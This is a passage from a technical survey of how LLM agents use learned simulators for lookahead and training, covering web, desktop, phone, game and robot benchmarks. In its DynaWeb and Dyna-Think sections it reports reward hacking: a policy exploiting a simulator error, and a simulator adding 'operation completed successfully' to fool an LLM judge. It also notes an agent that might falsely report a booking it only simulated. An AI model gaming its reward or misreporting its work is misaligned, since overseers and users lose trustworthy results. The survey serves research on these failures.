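Zhang and colleagues also tested clearing the memory regularly, so that it couldn't carry over between tasks. Exact matches in ScienceWorld fell from 51.6% to 20.7%, but planning success fell by only about one percentage point, partly because the planning agent kept its memory across its five attempts at the same task. Zhang and colleagues point out that a wrong prediction matters only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct after seeing the result. Agents can recover from many mistakes in these environments, so the results may understate the value of accurate predictions where actions are irreversible.

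When an agent improves after learning to predict, something other than better prediction may be the cause. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding it for predicting the next observation in ALFWorld, and its success rate rose from 11.5% to 37.3%. They then repeated the training with observations from unrelated moments in the data. Prediction accuracy fell from 57% to 27%, but the success rate still reached 34.6%. When a coin flip decided the rewards, the success rate reached 30.4%. In all these cases, the trained agents considered more alternatives and repeated themselves less.

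The result was similar for the training method used in *CoMAP*. The success rate was 29.3% with true observations and 26.7% with mismatched ones. This weakens the case that *CoMAP*'s gains come from a more accurate simulator. It is weaker evidence about WorldEvolver, which does no training and affects the agent only by showing it predictions.

### Retrieving outside documents

An agent with no experience of a site may still be able to use its help pages. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) supplies its simulator with tutorials for the software or website in use. Before the first action, the system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the task and has a language model rank them. At each step, the agent proposes one or more actions, and the simulator uses the tutorials to predict several steps after each. It then ranks the predicted sequences against each other. The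 agent executes the first action of the highest-ranked sequence and continues from the real screen.

Mei and colleagues tested R-WoM on 87 OSWorld tasks and 113 WebArena tasks for which tutorials were available. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results were:

| Method | OSWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Agent with tutorials, no simulator | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| WebDreamer, no tutorials | 31.2% | 31.9% |
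| R-WoM | 38.5% | 34.6% |

On OSWorld, the tutorials helped only when the simulator used them, but on WebArena most of the gain was available without a simulator. R-WoM also differs from WebDreamer in how it simulates and ranks outcomes, so the tutorials may not explain the whole difference between them.

Tutorials also made it useful to look further ahead. WebDreamer's success declined beyond two steps, while R-WoM's kept rising until about three. A tutorial can describe the third screen, so the simulator's prediction of that screen depends less on its guess about the second.

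R-WoM draws its corrections from written tutorials rather than fresh environment feedback. Each real screen resets the simulation's starting point, as in WebDreamer, but the agent's experience never changes the tutorials. If a site has changed since its tutorial was written, the simulator will repeat the outdated information on every visit. Mei and colleagues also generated about 1,300 tutorials from recorded runs on other tasks. With these, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate on OSWorld tasks that had no existing tutorials rose from 45.8% to 49.3%. The recordings were real experience, but the agent hadn't collected them during the test.

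Newer agents may gain less from lookahead. The ones that Nguyen and colleagues tested on OSWorld, which also had tutorials, got little or no benefit from it.

### Agreement is not evidence

A developer without real observations might check whether a simulator's predictions agree with each other, but they may all share the same mistake.

Mehta and Baviskar (2026), in *IMPLY*, measured this problem in robotics, with simulators that predict how far a box will slide when a puck hits it. The distance depends on the puck's speed and on the box's mass and friction. Several predictions at different speeds are consistent with each other if a single mass and friction can explain them all. Mehta and Baviskar find the best-fitting mass m and friction μ by minimizing

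Σ (f(v, m, μ) − log d)²

where v is the puck's speed, d is the sliding distance, and f gives the logarithm of the distance that physics predicts. In the self-consistency check, the sum covers only the simulator's own predictions. In the anchored check, it also includes two real pushes of the same box. A large remaining error means that no single box fits.

One test simulator always predicted a typical slide, regardless of the box. Its self-consistency error was 0.006, almost the same as the 0.005 of a simulator with the true physics. With the two real pushes, its error rose to 0.165, while the accurate simulator's was only 0.006.

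The same problem appeared in V-JEPA 2-AC, a learned video model that Mehta and Baviskar adapted to the task. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true distances when it was given two recorded pushes of the right box, but 0.05 when it was given pushes of a different box. Self-consistency favoured the predictions based on the right box for 52% of boxes, no better than chance, while the anchored check favoured them for 73%.

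The method needs a known physical law that connects the predictions, and Mehta and Baviskar didn't test language models. A ticket site, for example, has no equation linking a fare to its refund terms. An agent could still check the simulator's predictions against pages it has already loaded, such as the site's refund policy, and reject simulated bookings that contradict them, even if the bookings agree with each other. Real observations can also be misleading or hostile. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) shows that malicious input can mislead a simulator an agent relies on.

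## DynaWeb and Dyna-Think: training on imagined and real experience

WorldEvolver and R-WoM use a simulator to advise an agent whose weights stay fixed. A developer can also use the simulator to train the agent's policy, as Dyna and MBPO do. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to web agents, because an agent that practises on live sites can buy things or change account settings by mistake.

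### How DynaWeb trains an agent

Ding and colleagues built the simulator by fine-tuning GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on recorded web runs from an earlier project, NNetNav. Like Chae and colleagues, they trained the simulator to describe what each action changed. During practice, it first describes the change and then writes the page that would result.

The agent is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate NNetNav runs. Its further training repeats five steps:

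1. DynaWeb picks a real page from a stored run, either from the start of a task or from the middle.
2. The agent acts and the simulator predicts each new page, for at most five steps.
3. A language model judges whether the rollout completed the task, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
4. DynaWeb replaces half of the imagined rollouts, chosen at random, with expert runs recorded in real web environments.
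5. The learning algorithm compares each run's reward with the average for its group, and makes the actions in above-average runs more likely.

Starting from stored pages serves the same purpose as MBPO's branched rollouts.

### Results on WebArena and WebVoyager

Ding and colleagues compared DynaWeb with two other ways of improving a small Llama agent. The first, WebRL, collects the agent's own runs in web environments, scores them with a trained reward model, and uses them for reinforcement learning. The second, a lookahead agent, queries a simulator before every action, much as WebDreamer does. The table gives the mean success rate across five self-hosted sites in WebArena and thirteen live sites in WebVoyager.

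| Agent | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| NNetNav agent, before DynaWeb training | 15.8% | 28.5% |
| Lookahead at decision time | 22.4% | 25.1% |
| WebRL | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| DynaWeb | 31.0% | 35.4% |

Ding and colleagues give two WebVoyager figures for DynaWeb, 38.7% and 35.4%. The higher figure appears to be the result for Allrecipes alone, the first site in their list. The lower is the mean of all thirteen sites.

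DynaWeb's lead over WebRL on WebArena is about two standard errors if each agent attempted all 812 tasks once. Its lead over the lookahead agent is clearer, but the two may have had different prior training, since Ding and colleagues say only that the lookahead agent is based on Llama-3.1-8B. Practice in the simulator did not help on GitHub, where success fell from 14.1% to 11.2%. Ding and colleagues attribute the drop to long tasks with many possible actions and fast-changing pages.

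### Why four or five steps worked best

DynaWeb's success was highest when imagined rollouts averaged four to five steps. MBPO did well with one-step rollouts on several tasks because its robots earned a reward at every step and it learned to estimate later rewards. DynaWeb gives a reward only for completing the task. A one-step rollout can earn that reward only if it starts one step from the end, so very short rollouts teach the agent little.

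Longer rollouts did worse because of simulator errors. Ding and colleagues found that when an action changed only part of the page, the predicted change matched the real one 97% of the time. About 36% of actions opened a substantially different page, and GPT-5, acting as judge, rated about 12% of the predictions for those actions completely wrong.

These figures imply that about 6% of predictions are badly wrong, if every mismatch on a partial change counts as an error. If errors are independent, 28% of five-step rollouts and almost half of ten-step rollouts contain at least one. The true proportions may be higher, because errors can compound. GPT-5 also labeled a page completely wrong only if it failed on several criteria, so a page with the right layout but the wrong price could be left out of the 12%.

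The exact limit is uncertain because the training settings give a maximum of ten steps, while the experiment description gives five.

### What the expert runs contribute

When Ding and colleagues trained the agent on imagined rollouts alone, it tended to do worse than an agent trained only to imitate recorded runs. When about 40% of the runs were real, it did substantially better than the imitation-only agent, and adding more real runs helped little. They conclude that real data stabilize training and correct the simulator's biases.

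Imitation is another possible explanation. Suppose a group contains four expert runs, which all receive a reward of 1, and four imagined runs, one of which succeeds. The average reward is 0.625, so the update makes the actions in all four expert runs more likely, as imitation training would. The agent had already trained on the dataset the expert runs came from, which limits how much more it could learn from them, but further training on the same examples may have helped.

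A test with a weaker simulator suggests that imitation isn't the whole explanation. Ding and colleagues repeated the agent's training using GPT-oss-120b without fine-tuning as the simulator, and kept everything else the same. The agent reached 20.9% on WebArena and 28.6% on WebVoyager, compared with 31.0% and 35.4% with the fine-tuned simulator. Both agents used the same expert runs, so those runs can't account for the difference. They could still account for much of the gain over the starting agent, if practice in the untuned simulator harmed the agent and the expert runs only partly made up for it. Training an agent for equally long on expert runs alone would show how much imitation contributes.

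### Practising in a simulator that never changes

DynaWeb uses real runs to train the policy but, unlike the full Dyna loop, doesn't use them to update the simulator once practice begins. The new policy may try things that don't appear in the expert runs. Two studies outside web browsing show what can happen when a policy does this.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) trained a policy for a team battle game in which ten heroes fight and destroy towers. On its own training data, the simulator predicted about the right number of tower falls, and 71% of the falls it predicted were real. On 100 real games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times the real number, and only 29% were real. A simulator retrained on the policy's newest games predicted 1.16 times the real number, and 52% were real. During one collapse in training, no measurement inside the simulator tracked the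 number of real wins, so developers could have detected the problem only by playing real games.

The second study shows more directly that a policy can exploit a simulator's error. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner for a robot arm through a frozen simulator. When the gripper missed a cube, the simulator predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. Better search could not fix this, so the researchers ran the planner in the real environment, trained the simulator on the resulting runs, including the failures, and then retrained the planner. On the harder tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one simulator and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The study does not establish when such exploitation will return.

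The policy can also exploit DynaWeb's reward. The judge sees the imagined pages, so if the simulator adds a free-cancellation notice to a ticket site and the agent reports it, the judge may mark the task as complete. The judge can also be biased. The Qwen team found this when it used a language model as judge to train the simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions, which raised its scores without making it more accurate. Among other remedies, the team based a tenth of the reward on fixed rules that such phrases couldn't influence.

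Developers could check for both problems by comparing an agent's success in the simulator with its success on real sites, as Janner and colleagues did for Hopper.

### WebEvolver: retraining the simulator on the agent's runs

*WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) updates the simulator as the agent improves. Both start as copies of Llama-3.3-70B. In each round, the agent attempts about 1,500 tasks on live sites, and the agent and simulator are both trained on the runs that the original model judges successful. After two rounds, an agent practises in the simulator for up to seven steps on tasks that failed on the real sites. The imagined runs that look successful are then added to the real ones as training data.

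On 473 WebVoyager tasks, the first round of real runs raised success from 33.0% to 38.7%, and two further rounds added nothing. Adding the imagined runs raised success to 42.5%, compared with 39.0% for artificial runs written without a simulator. The imagined runs' gain of 3.8 percentage points over the first round could be due to chance.

Fang and colleagues chose imagined runs in a way that could favour simulator errors. They used only tasks that the agent had failed in real execution, and kept only runs that succeeded in the simulator. Some of these runs were probably real improvements, but others may have succeeded because the simulator was too lenient. They argue that invented pages matter little because the agent is learning to choose actions rather than predict pages, and that such pages may even add useful variety. This argument works for a page of invented but plausible products,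 but not for a page that shows an action succeeding when it would really fail.

Retraining on real runs improved mainly the simulator's predictions of the next few pages. Between the first and second rounds, GPT-4o's overall rating of the first predicted page rose from 51% to 73%, while its rating of the fourth and later pages rose only from 38% to 45%.

The same simulator helped more when the trained agent used it for lookahead. Success on WebVoyager rose to 46.2% with one step of lookahead and 51.4% with two. GPT-4o both chose among the imagined outcomes and judged which tasks succeeded, so some of this gain may come from actions that GPT-4o tends to rate highly. On the 53 Mind2Web-Live tasks, one step did slightly better than two.

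### Dyna-Think: one model that acts and predicts

*Dyna-Think* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, June 2025) trains one model, Qwen2.5-32B, both to use a computer and to predict what its actions will do. The training has two stages and uses no imagined runs.

In the first stage, the model learns from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. R1's reasoning is long and often unfocused, so GPT-4o cuts each example down to the reasoning, the final action, and any prediction about that action. Training on the shortened examples gave slightly better results than training on the full ones, and the model wrote about half as much text.

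In the second stage, the model works on a virtual computer and learns from the results. The main experiment used 116 real runs. All of them trained the model to predict, and the 35 best successful ones then trained it to act. Yu and colleagues tried three forms of prediction data:

- **Next observation:** the model predicts the full text of the next screen.
- **Change:** it predicts only what the action changes.
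- **Critique:** GPT-4o compares the model's prediction with the real result and writes a criticism, which the model learns to produce itself. If the model plans to copy a file into a folder, for example, the criticism may be that it should first check that the folder exists.

They compared these with training on the successful real runs alone, and with a conventional Dyna method modelled on WebEvolver. That method trained a separate simulator on the same 116 runs and added 59 successful imagined runs to the 35 real ones.

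| Training after the first stage | OSWorld, average | OSWorld, best of three attempts | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 35.6% | 26.9% |
| Successful real runs | 23.2% | 38.5% | 28.4% |
| Successful real and imagined runs | 24.1% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| Real runs, predicting the next observation | 25.9% | 43.1% | 34.9% |
| Real runs, predicting the change | 23.2% | 38.5% | Not reported |
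| Real runs, predicting the critique | 26.6% | 44.3% | 32.8% |

The OSWorld figures cover 174 tasks in five kinds of application. Newer agents score far higher on that benchmark, so the differences between rows are more informative than the totals. WindowsAgentArena tests the same skills on a different operating system that the model was not trained on.

Imagined runs made little difference on the familiar system and lowered success by 7.5 percentage points on the unfamiliar one. The simulator was trained on only 116 runs and was probably poor, so this result is weak evidence about larger simulators. In this test, the same real data were more useful for teaching the agent to predict than for building a separate simulator.

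In Dyna-Think, training the agent to predict only the change in state was no better than training it on successful runs alone. DynaWeb's simulator also predicts only the change, but it does so to produce accurate pages for the agent to practise on, whereas Dyna-Think uses prediction as an exercise for the agent itself.

Yu and colleagues also checked the predictions in the model's reasoning against what happened. After the first stage, 39% were correct. Training on successful runs raised this to 47%, and adding critiques raised it to 56%. When they then added 703 more real runs for prediction training, the model solved more tasks at least once in three attempts, but it wasn't much more consistent.

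### Dyna-Mind: learning from real alternatives

Dyna-Think's first stage trains a model to imitate R1's unchecked predictions, so the model can also learn R1's mistakes. A follow-up, *Dyna-Mind* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), replaces these predictions with real results. From each state, an agent tries several sequences of actions in the environment. A language model then summarizes and compares the results and picks an action. The resulting text reads like an agent thinking through its options, but every outcome it predicts is true. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, learns to write this kind of reasoning without trying the alternatives.

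In the second stage, the smaller model writes a plan, the environment executes it, and the model rewrites its reasoning after seeing the real results. Training rewards rewrites that complete the task and do better than ordinary attempts. This alternates with standard reinforcement learning, in which the model doesn't see the results in advance. The prediction score in the table is another language model's rating of the agent's predictions, from 0 to 1.

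| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld prediction score | Sokoban success | Sokoban prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying R1's reasoning | 59.4% | 0.34 | 72.5% | 0.61 |
| Dyna-Think, both stages | 63.2% | 0.36 | 74.0% | 0.62 |
| Copying reasoning built from real results | 78.9% | 0.37 | 71.9% | 0.62 |
| The same, then standard reinforcement learning | 87.0% | 0.38 | 79.1% | 0.62 |
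| The same, then Dyna-Mind's second stage | 92.5% | 0.43 | 82.5% | 0.67 |

The real results helped in ALFWorld but not in Sokoban, where R1's predictions were already almost perfect. We can compare the two kinds of copied reasoning fairly because both used only tasks that every method had solved.

Better prediction explains only part of the improvement. In ALFWorld, reasoning built from real results raised success by almost 20 percentage points over R1's reasoning, while the prediction score rose by only 0.03. Standard reinforcement learning then added eight points with almost no change in the prediction score. The agent may have learned mainly to compare several options before acting.

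On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a virtual phone, Dyna-Mind's second stage reached 31.8%, compared with 27.8% for standard reinforcement learning. Each attempt took 15 to 20 minutes, and the first stage tried 16 alternatives from each state. Like tree search, the first stage needs an environment that can return to an earlier state.

### Whether the predictions need to be right

Che and colleagues found that agents improved almost as much when they learned to predict observations from unrelated moments. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test and got a different result. Their method, PaW, adds prediction to ordinary reinforcement learning. As the agent practises in the real environment, the same model also learns to predict the result of each action. This needs no extra real actions and adds about 2% to training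 time.

The difficulty is that observations contain details that nobody could predict, such as product codes. Standard language-model training pushes hardest on the words to which the model gave the lowest probability, so it would concentrate on these. PaW uses a different penalty for each word:

penalty = 1 − p if p ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

Here p is the probability the model gave the correct word. Training pushes up the model's score for that word with strength p(1 − p), instead of the standard 1 − p. For a random code with p = 0.001, the push falls from 0.999 to 0.001. For a more predictable word with p = 0.2, it falls only from 0.8 to 0.16. Words above the threshold get no push, because the model already predicts them well enough. PaW also reduces the weight of prediction training as the agent gets better at a task.

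| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With true observations (PaW) | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With observations from other actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| With random words | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| With true observations and the standard penalty | 68.5% | 57.2% |

Most of the gain disappeared when the observations didn't match the actions. One possible reason this differs from Che and colleagues' result is that their agents trained only on prediction, so any training that made them consider more alternatives could help. PaW's agents already got that practice from reinforcement learning, so the main thing prediction could add was correct information about the environment. The gains were smaller for larger models. With Qwen2.5-7B, PaW added three percentage points in ALFWorld and four in WebShop.

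PaW's agent doesn't write out predictions while doing a task. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes this as a trade-off because the agent produces shorter outputs but can't use a simulation to choose its next action. PaW also trains the agent to predict only one step ahead, so it doesn't address compounding error.

The Qwen team found that prediction training can improve an agent even without practice at acting. It trained a 35-billion-parameter model only to predict observations, then tested it as an agent. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%, and its scores rose on six other benchmarks. The share of correct predictions in its reasoning on the command-line tasks rose from 70% to 78%. The team did not report a control with mismatched observations, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from accurate prediction.

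### When simulated practice matches real practice

Other experiments in *Qwen-AgentWorld* seem to contradict DynaWeb's finding that an agent needs real runs. The Qwen team trained two copies of the same 35-billion-parameter agent to collect information from the web. One practised with a live search engine and the other entirely in simulation. The team tested both on WideSearch, where an agent fills in tables with facts from the real web. After 60 training steps, the score for individual table cells rose from 34.0% to 45.6% with real practice and to 50.3% with simulated practice.

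The simulated practice took place in about 1,000 fictional worlds. For each one, the team built a database of 300 to 500 invented facts, such as a ranking of smartphones in 2029, and used it to compute the answers to the practice questions. The simulator acted as a search engine for that world.

This design avoids a problem that DynaWeb can't. DynaWeb's simulator imitates existing websites, so if it shows a wrong price, the agent may learn to rely on the error. In a fictional world, the database determines what is true, and the agent's answer can be checked against it. The simulator only has to stay consistent with the database and behave enough like a search engine for the agent's habits to transfer. This may explain why the method worked for search even though the simulator imitated search worst of all, scoring 38 out of 100 on the team's accuracy test, compared with 68 for software engineering.

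The simulated search engine was also deliberately harder to use than a real one. Its result summaries left out part of the answer, so the agent had to open the full pages. During training, the average number of pages it opened per task rose from 2.5 to 4.0, while the agent trained with the live search engine learned to open fewer, averaging 1.5. The higher score therefore doesn't show that simulated search engines train agents better than real ones. A developer could shorten a live search engine's summaries too, and the agent might learn the same habit.

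Simulated practice worked less well when the simulator had little information. The team trained agents to use software tools, with and without detailed instructions for the simulator. The instructions described the hidden state of the environment, such as the contents of a database, and specified how the simulator should respond, including which errors to introduce. The team derived these instructions from successful runs with real tools.

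| Benchmark | Before training | Simulated practice, no instructions | Simulated practice, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4% | 31.5% | 36.1% |
| MCPMark | 21.5% | 24.6% | 33.8% |

Without the instructions, success fell slightly on one benchmark and rose by about four tasks out of 127 on the other. The instructions gave the simulator information and also made the practice harder, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The team identifies a detailed starting state as the main requirement.

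Simulator quality also mattered. For OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent platform, the team expanded a small number of real runs into 4,000 simulated environments. Practice with the team's largest simulator raised the score on one benchmark from 47.9 to 55.0. When the simulator was Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model without the special training, the score was 47.8.

These experiments still use real experience, but they use it before the agent starts practising. More than 10 million recorded interactions were used to train the simulator, and real experience also supplied the starting states for the tool and OpenClaw tasks. DynaWeb's simulator was trained on much less real data, and its agent also needed real runs during practice.

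What the agent has to learn also matters. Practice on fictional ticket sites could teach an agent to open the refund terms before it pays, but not what the terms are on the site where it will book.

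## Agents that misuse an accurate simulator

In most of the experiments so far, an agent that did badly with a simulator may have done so because the predictions were wrong. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) ruled out that explanation in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. In their game and robot tasks, the simulator is a copy of the environment, so its predictions are accurate. Most of the models they tested still did slightly worse with the simulator than without it.

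### Choosing between simulating and acting

The agents see the environment as images and work on four tasks. FrozenLake is an ice-crossing game, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle. In Navigation, the agents walk through a simulated house towards an object, and in PrimitiveSkill they control a robot arm that picks up, places and pushes blocks.

At each turn, the agent either takes up to three real actions or simulates up to three. If it simulates, the program copies the current environment, runs the actions in the copy, and returns at most three images of what happened, leaving the real environment unchanged. Real and simulated results go into a single history, which the agent reads before its next turn. An episode ends after 15 turns if the agent has not finished. In the published algorithm, a simulation uses up a turn just as a real action does.

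Qian and colleagues ran each model in three conditions:

- **Hidden:** the instructions don't mention a simulator, and the agent can only act.
- **Optional:** the instructions describe the simulator and give an example of its use, and the agent decides whether to call it.
- **Compulsory:** the instructions tell the agent to simulate before every real action.

This setup is a nearly ideal case of short lookahead anchored by real execution. The agent looks at most three steps ahead, every simulation starts from the true state, and the agent sees the real result after it acts.

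### Success in the three conditions

The table gives average success over the four tasks. The reported rates imply a total of 684 episodes per model across these tasks. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the model simulated at least once when it had the choice.

| Model | Hidden | Optional | Compulsory | Episodes with simulation, when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
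| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

With optional access to the simulator, six of the seven models outside the GPT-5 family did worse. The two GPT-5 models did slightly better, but chance could explain that. GPT-5 completed about 64 episodes that it had failed without the simulator, and failed about 58 that it had completed without it. Its clearest gain was in FrozenLake, where success rose from 77% to 89% when simulation was optional and 91% when it was compulsory. The Llama models simulated most readily but did not benefit on average.

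The paper's results include larger losses than the "up to 5%" its summary reports when simulation is available or enforced. Llama-4-Maverick lost eight percentage points when simulation was optional, and GPT-5-mini lost 25 when it was compulsory.

The turn limit may cause much of the damage in the compulsory condition. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in 14.4 turns, which left about two turns for real actions, compared with nine when the simulator was hidden. Every model's average episode length rose, from between 7 and 10 turns to between 11 and 14, although Qian and colleagues say that it barely differed between conditions. An agent that spends its turns on simulation can fail even if it understands everything it sees. A fairer test would allow the same number of real actions in every condition.

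The turn limit can't fully explain the drop in success. On the robot task, GPT-5 used an average of 6.9 turns without the simulator. When it was required to simulate, it had an average of 9.6 turns left for real actions, but its success rate still fell from 19% to 9%.

### How often the models simulated, and how often it hurt

In a second set of tests, Qian and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions about pictures and let them ask Wan2.1, a video generator, to show how a scene would change. Five of the nine models used it on fewer than 1% of questions, and GPT-5 never did. This didn't hurt GPT-5's accuracy, which was 68% without the generator and 67% when the instructions required it. Wan2.1 also makes mistakes, so these tests are weaker evidence about how models use accurate predictions.

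They also report that agents misused about 15% of predictions, without explaining how they counted misuse. That figure is close to the 14% of episodes, across all models and the four agent tasks, that succeeded with the simulator hidden and failed with it available. Another 11% failed with the simulator hidden and succeeded with it available.

Those changes are a poor measure of misuse, because many happened without any simulation. In Navigation, Qwen2.5-VL-72B called the simulator in only one of 300 episodes, yet 16% of its episodes changed from success to failure and 15% from failure to success. The longer instructions or ordinary variation between runs must have caused nearly all of these changes. The net losses are a more reliable measure than the 15%, though they also include any effect of the longer instructions.

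### Three kinds of error

To find out how simulation led agents to make mistakes, Qian and colleagues read 60 pairs of runs and listed the causes. GPT-4o then labelled the remaining cases, and its main label matched the human one in 82% of the 60. GPT-4o had to explain the difference between a run with the simulator and one without, so it may have attributed some differences to simulation that would have arisen anyway.

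The errors fall into three groups, which the ticket site can illustrate:

- **Asking the wrong question.** The agent simulates when it has no need to, doesn't simulate when it should, or makes a request that can't settle what it needs to know. A ticket agent that wants a refundable fare might simulate clicking the cheapest one and learn only that a passenger form appears.
- **Misreading the answer.** The agent draws the wrong conclusion from a correct prediction. It might see "free changes" on the simulated confirmation page and conclude that the ticket is refundable.
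- **Using the answer badly.** The agent ignores a useful prediction because it is already confident, or keeps simulating without getting anywhere. It might compare the same three fares again and again until the session expires.

In the game and robot tasks, repeated actions and excessive planning were prominent causes of failure. Success was also lower in episodes with more simulator calls. This doesn't show that the extra simulation lowered success, because agents probably simulate more when a task is hard, and each call left one fewer turn for acting.

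On their project page, Qian and colleagues say that agents tend to use simulation to confirm a guess rather than to compare alternatives. With a video generator this can reinforce a mistake, because the generator tends to show whatever the agent describes. An exact copy of the environment won't confirm a false prediction, but an agent that tests only one plan won't find out if another would have worked better. The instructions may have encouraged this habit. In each of their worked examples the agent simulates a single plan, and in most of the examples for the compulsory condition it then carries out that plan.

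A shorter lookahead would not correct any of these errors, since the agents were already simulating three actions or fewer. Fresh observations help only after the agent acts, so they would show the ticket agent that it had bought a non-refundable fare but wouldn't make it simulate the refund page beforehand.

### Imagined and real results in one history

When an agent's history contains both simulated and real results, the agent can mistake a simulated move for one it has made. A Sokoban agent that has only simulated pushing a box to the right may plan its next move as though the box had moved. Its plan then starts from the wrong state, even though the simulator made no error. An agent on a ticket site might tell the user that it has booked a seat when it has only simulated the confirmation page.

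Qian and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but their prompts make it plausible. The published algorithm labels each entry in the history as real or simulated, but the prompts for each task include only one feedback message, which says that the agent's actions have led to the current state. If simulated results came back in that message, the agent was told that an imagined move had really happened. The compulsory instructions include repeated warnings that simulation does not move anything in the environment, but the optional ones include none.

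The instructions may also be partly why agents overrode correct predictions in favour of their own reasoning. They describe the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", which is sensible advice for a learned simulator but wrong for an exact copy.

Qian and colleagues suggest, but did not test, dividing the work among separate modules. One would choose whether to simulate or act, another would compare results with what the agent expected, and a third would store observations and the task's goals.

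### Designs that always simulate

WebDreamer also simulates before acting, but its software makes most of the decisions that these agents got wrong. The model never chooses whether to simulate, can't test only one guess when several actions remain, and can't loop between simulations. The imagined pages also don't count against its limit on real steps. Qian and colleagues' poor results with compulsory simulation are therefore weak evidence against designs like WebDreamer's.

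*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* draws a related distinction between simulators that generate possible futures to choose from and those that check or rewrite an action the agent has already proposed. An agent that decides for itself how to use a simulator tends to use it for checking.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B appears in both kinds of test. Its average success stayed at 20% when it had optional access to an exact simulator. In *WM-R1*, Han and Qian (2026) put it in a fixed procedure that proposes actions, simulates them and selects one. (Tianwen Qian is not the Cheng Qian who led the first experiment.) Success on the AndroidWorld phone tasks rose from 22.4% to 28.7%, even though the simulator was learned and imperfect. The two tests used different tasks, and a gain of that size on 116 tasks could be chance, but the comparison suggests that the procedure for using a simulator can matter as much as the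 simulator's accuracy.

*Model-Based Imaginative Planning for Embodied Agents* (2026) also uses simulation in every decision. It reports consistent advantages in ALFWorld over fine-tuned agents and other methods that use extra computation at decision time. However, its simulator also refines its predictions from the history of real interaction, so constant simulation may not be the main cause of these gains.

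A fixed procedure still needs a judge that can interpret the predictions correctly. In the desktop experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the judge often could not tell whether a task was progressing, even from real screenshots. Simulating every time can also add confusion. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) found that some imagined views were redundant or misleading for questions about spatial layout, and recommends simulating only when the available images are not enough.

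### Training agents to decide when to simulate

Qian and colleagues changed only the prompts and did not train any models. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, left out Claude and Gemini because of cost, ran each episode once, and used only visual tasks. Newer models, or agents that read text, may use a simulator better. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes MCP-Cosmos, a system in which simulating before execution improved agents' use of software tools. But the survey still lists when to simulate and how to use the result as the main unsolved problems.

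Imagine-then-Plan trains an agent to choose a lookahead depth, including zero, by charging it for every imagined step. Later methods reward the decision to simulate more directly. *Thinking with Imagination* (2026) trains a model that answers questions about spatial scenes in two phases. In the first, the model earns a bonus for calling the simulator, up to a maximum number of calls, because otherwise it might settle into answering directly before it had learned how to simulate. In the second, training compares its result with an attempt made without the simulator:

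gain = e − e_direct

Here e is the score of the answer given with simulation, and e_direct is the score when the prompt forbids simulation. Simulating gains the model nothing if it can already answer correctly without it. This addresses the decision of whether to simulate, which prompted models made by habit, although a question with one correct answer is easier to score this way than a single step in a long task.

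*World Models Meet Language Models* (2026) also trains a model to simulate selectively and to reject misleading results. The trained model simulated on 42.5% of examples. Its accuracy was lower on the examples where it simulated more than once, which were also the harder ones. This supports the view that repeated calls are often a sign of difficulty rather than its cause.

Han and Qian train a phone agent that can call the simulator in the middle of its reasoning. Besides rewarding success and short runs, they compare the number of calls in each run with the average for other attempts at the same task. If the average is four, the call reward is:

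| Outcome | Two calls | Six calls |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Task failed | −0.55 | −0.10 |

The agent thus learns to simulate less on tasks it can complete and more on tasks it fails. The trained 7-billion-parameter agent completed 39.8% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 28.7% for the same base model using the fixed procedure. An agent trained by a similar method without a simulator reached 30.8%. The training also gave the agent practice on 2,000 tasks, so better decisions about when to simulate may account for only part of the gain.

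All of that practice took place inside the simulator. The same simulator produced both the preview of an action and the screen that followed when the agent took it, so previews matched outcomes far more reliably than they would on a real phone. Such training can teach an agent when a preview is worth making, but it gives the agent no experience of wrong previews. To get that experience, the agent has to take some of the actions on a real device and compare the resulting screens with the previews.

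## When the real action cannot be undone

A phone agent that checks its previews by taking real actions will eventually preview sending a text message or making a purchase. Sending the message would show whether the preview was accurate, but the recipient would already have it. Taking a real action to correct the simulator can therefore cause the harm that the agent was using the simulator to avoid. The agent or its developer has to decide which real actions are worth taking for the information they give.

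### A rule for acting to learn

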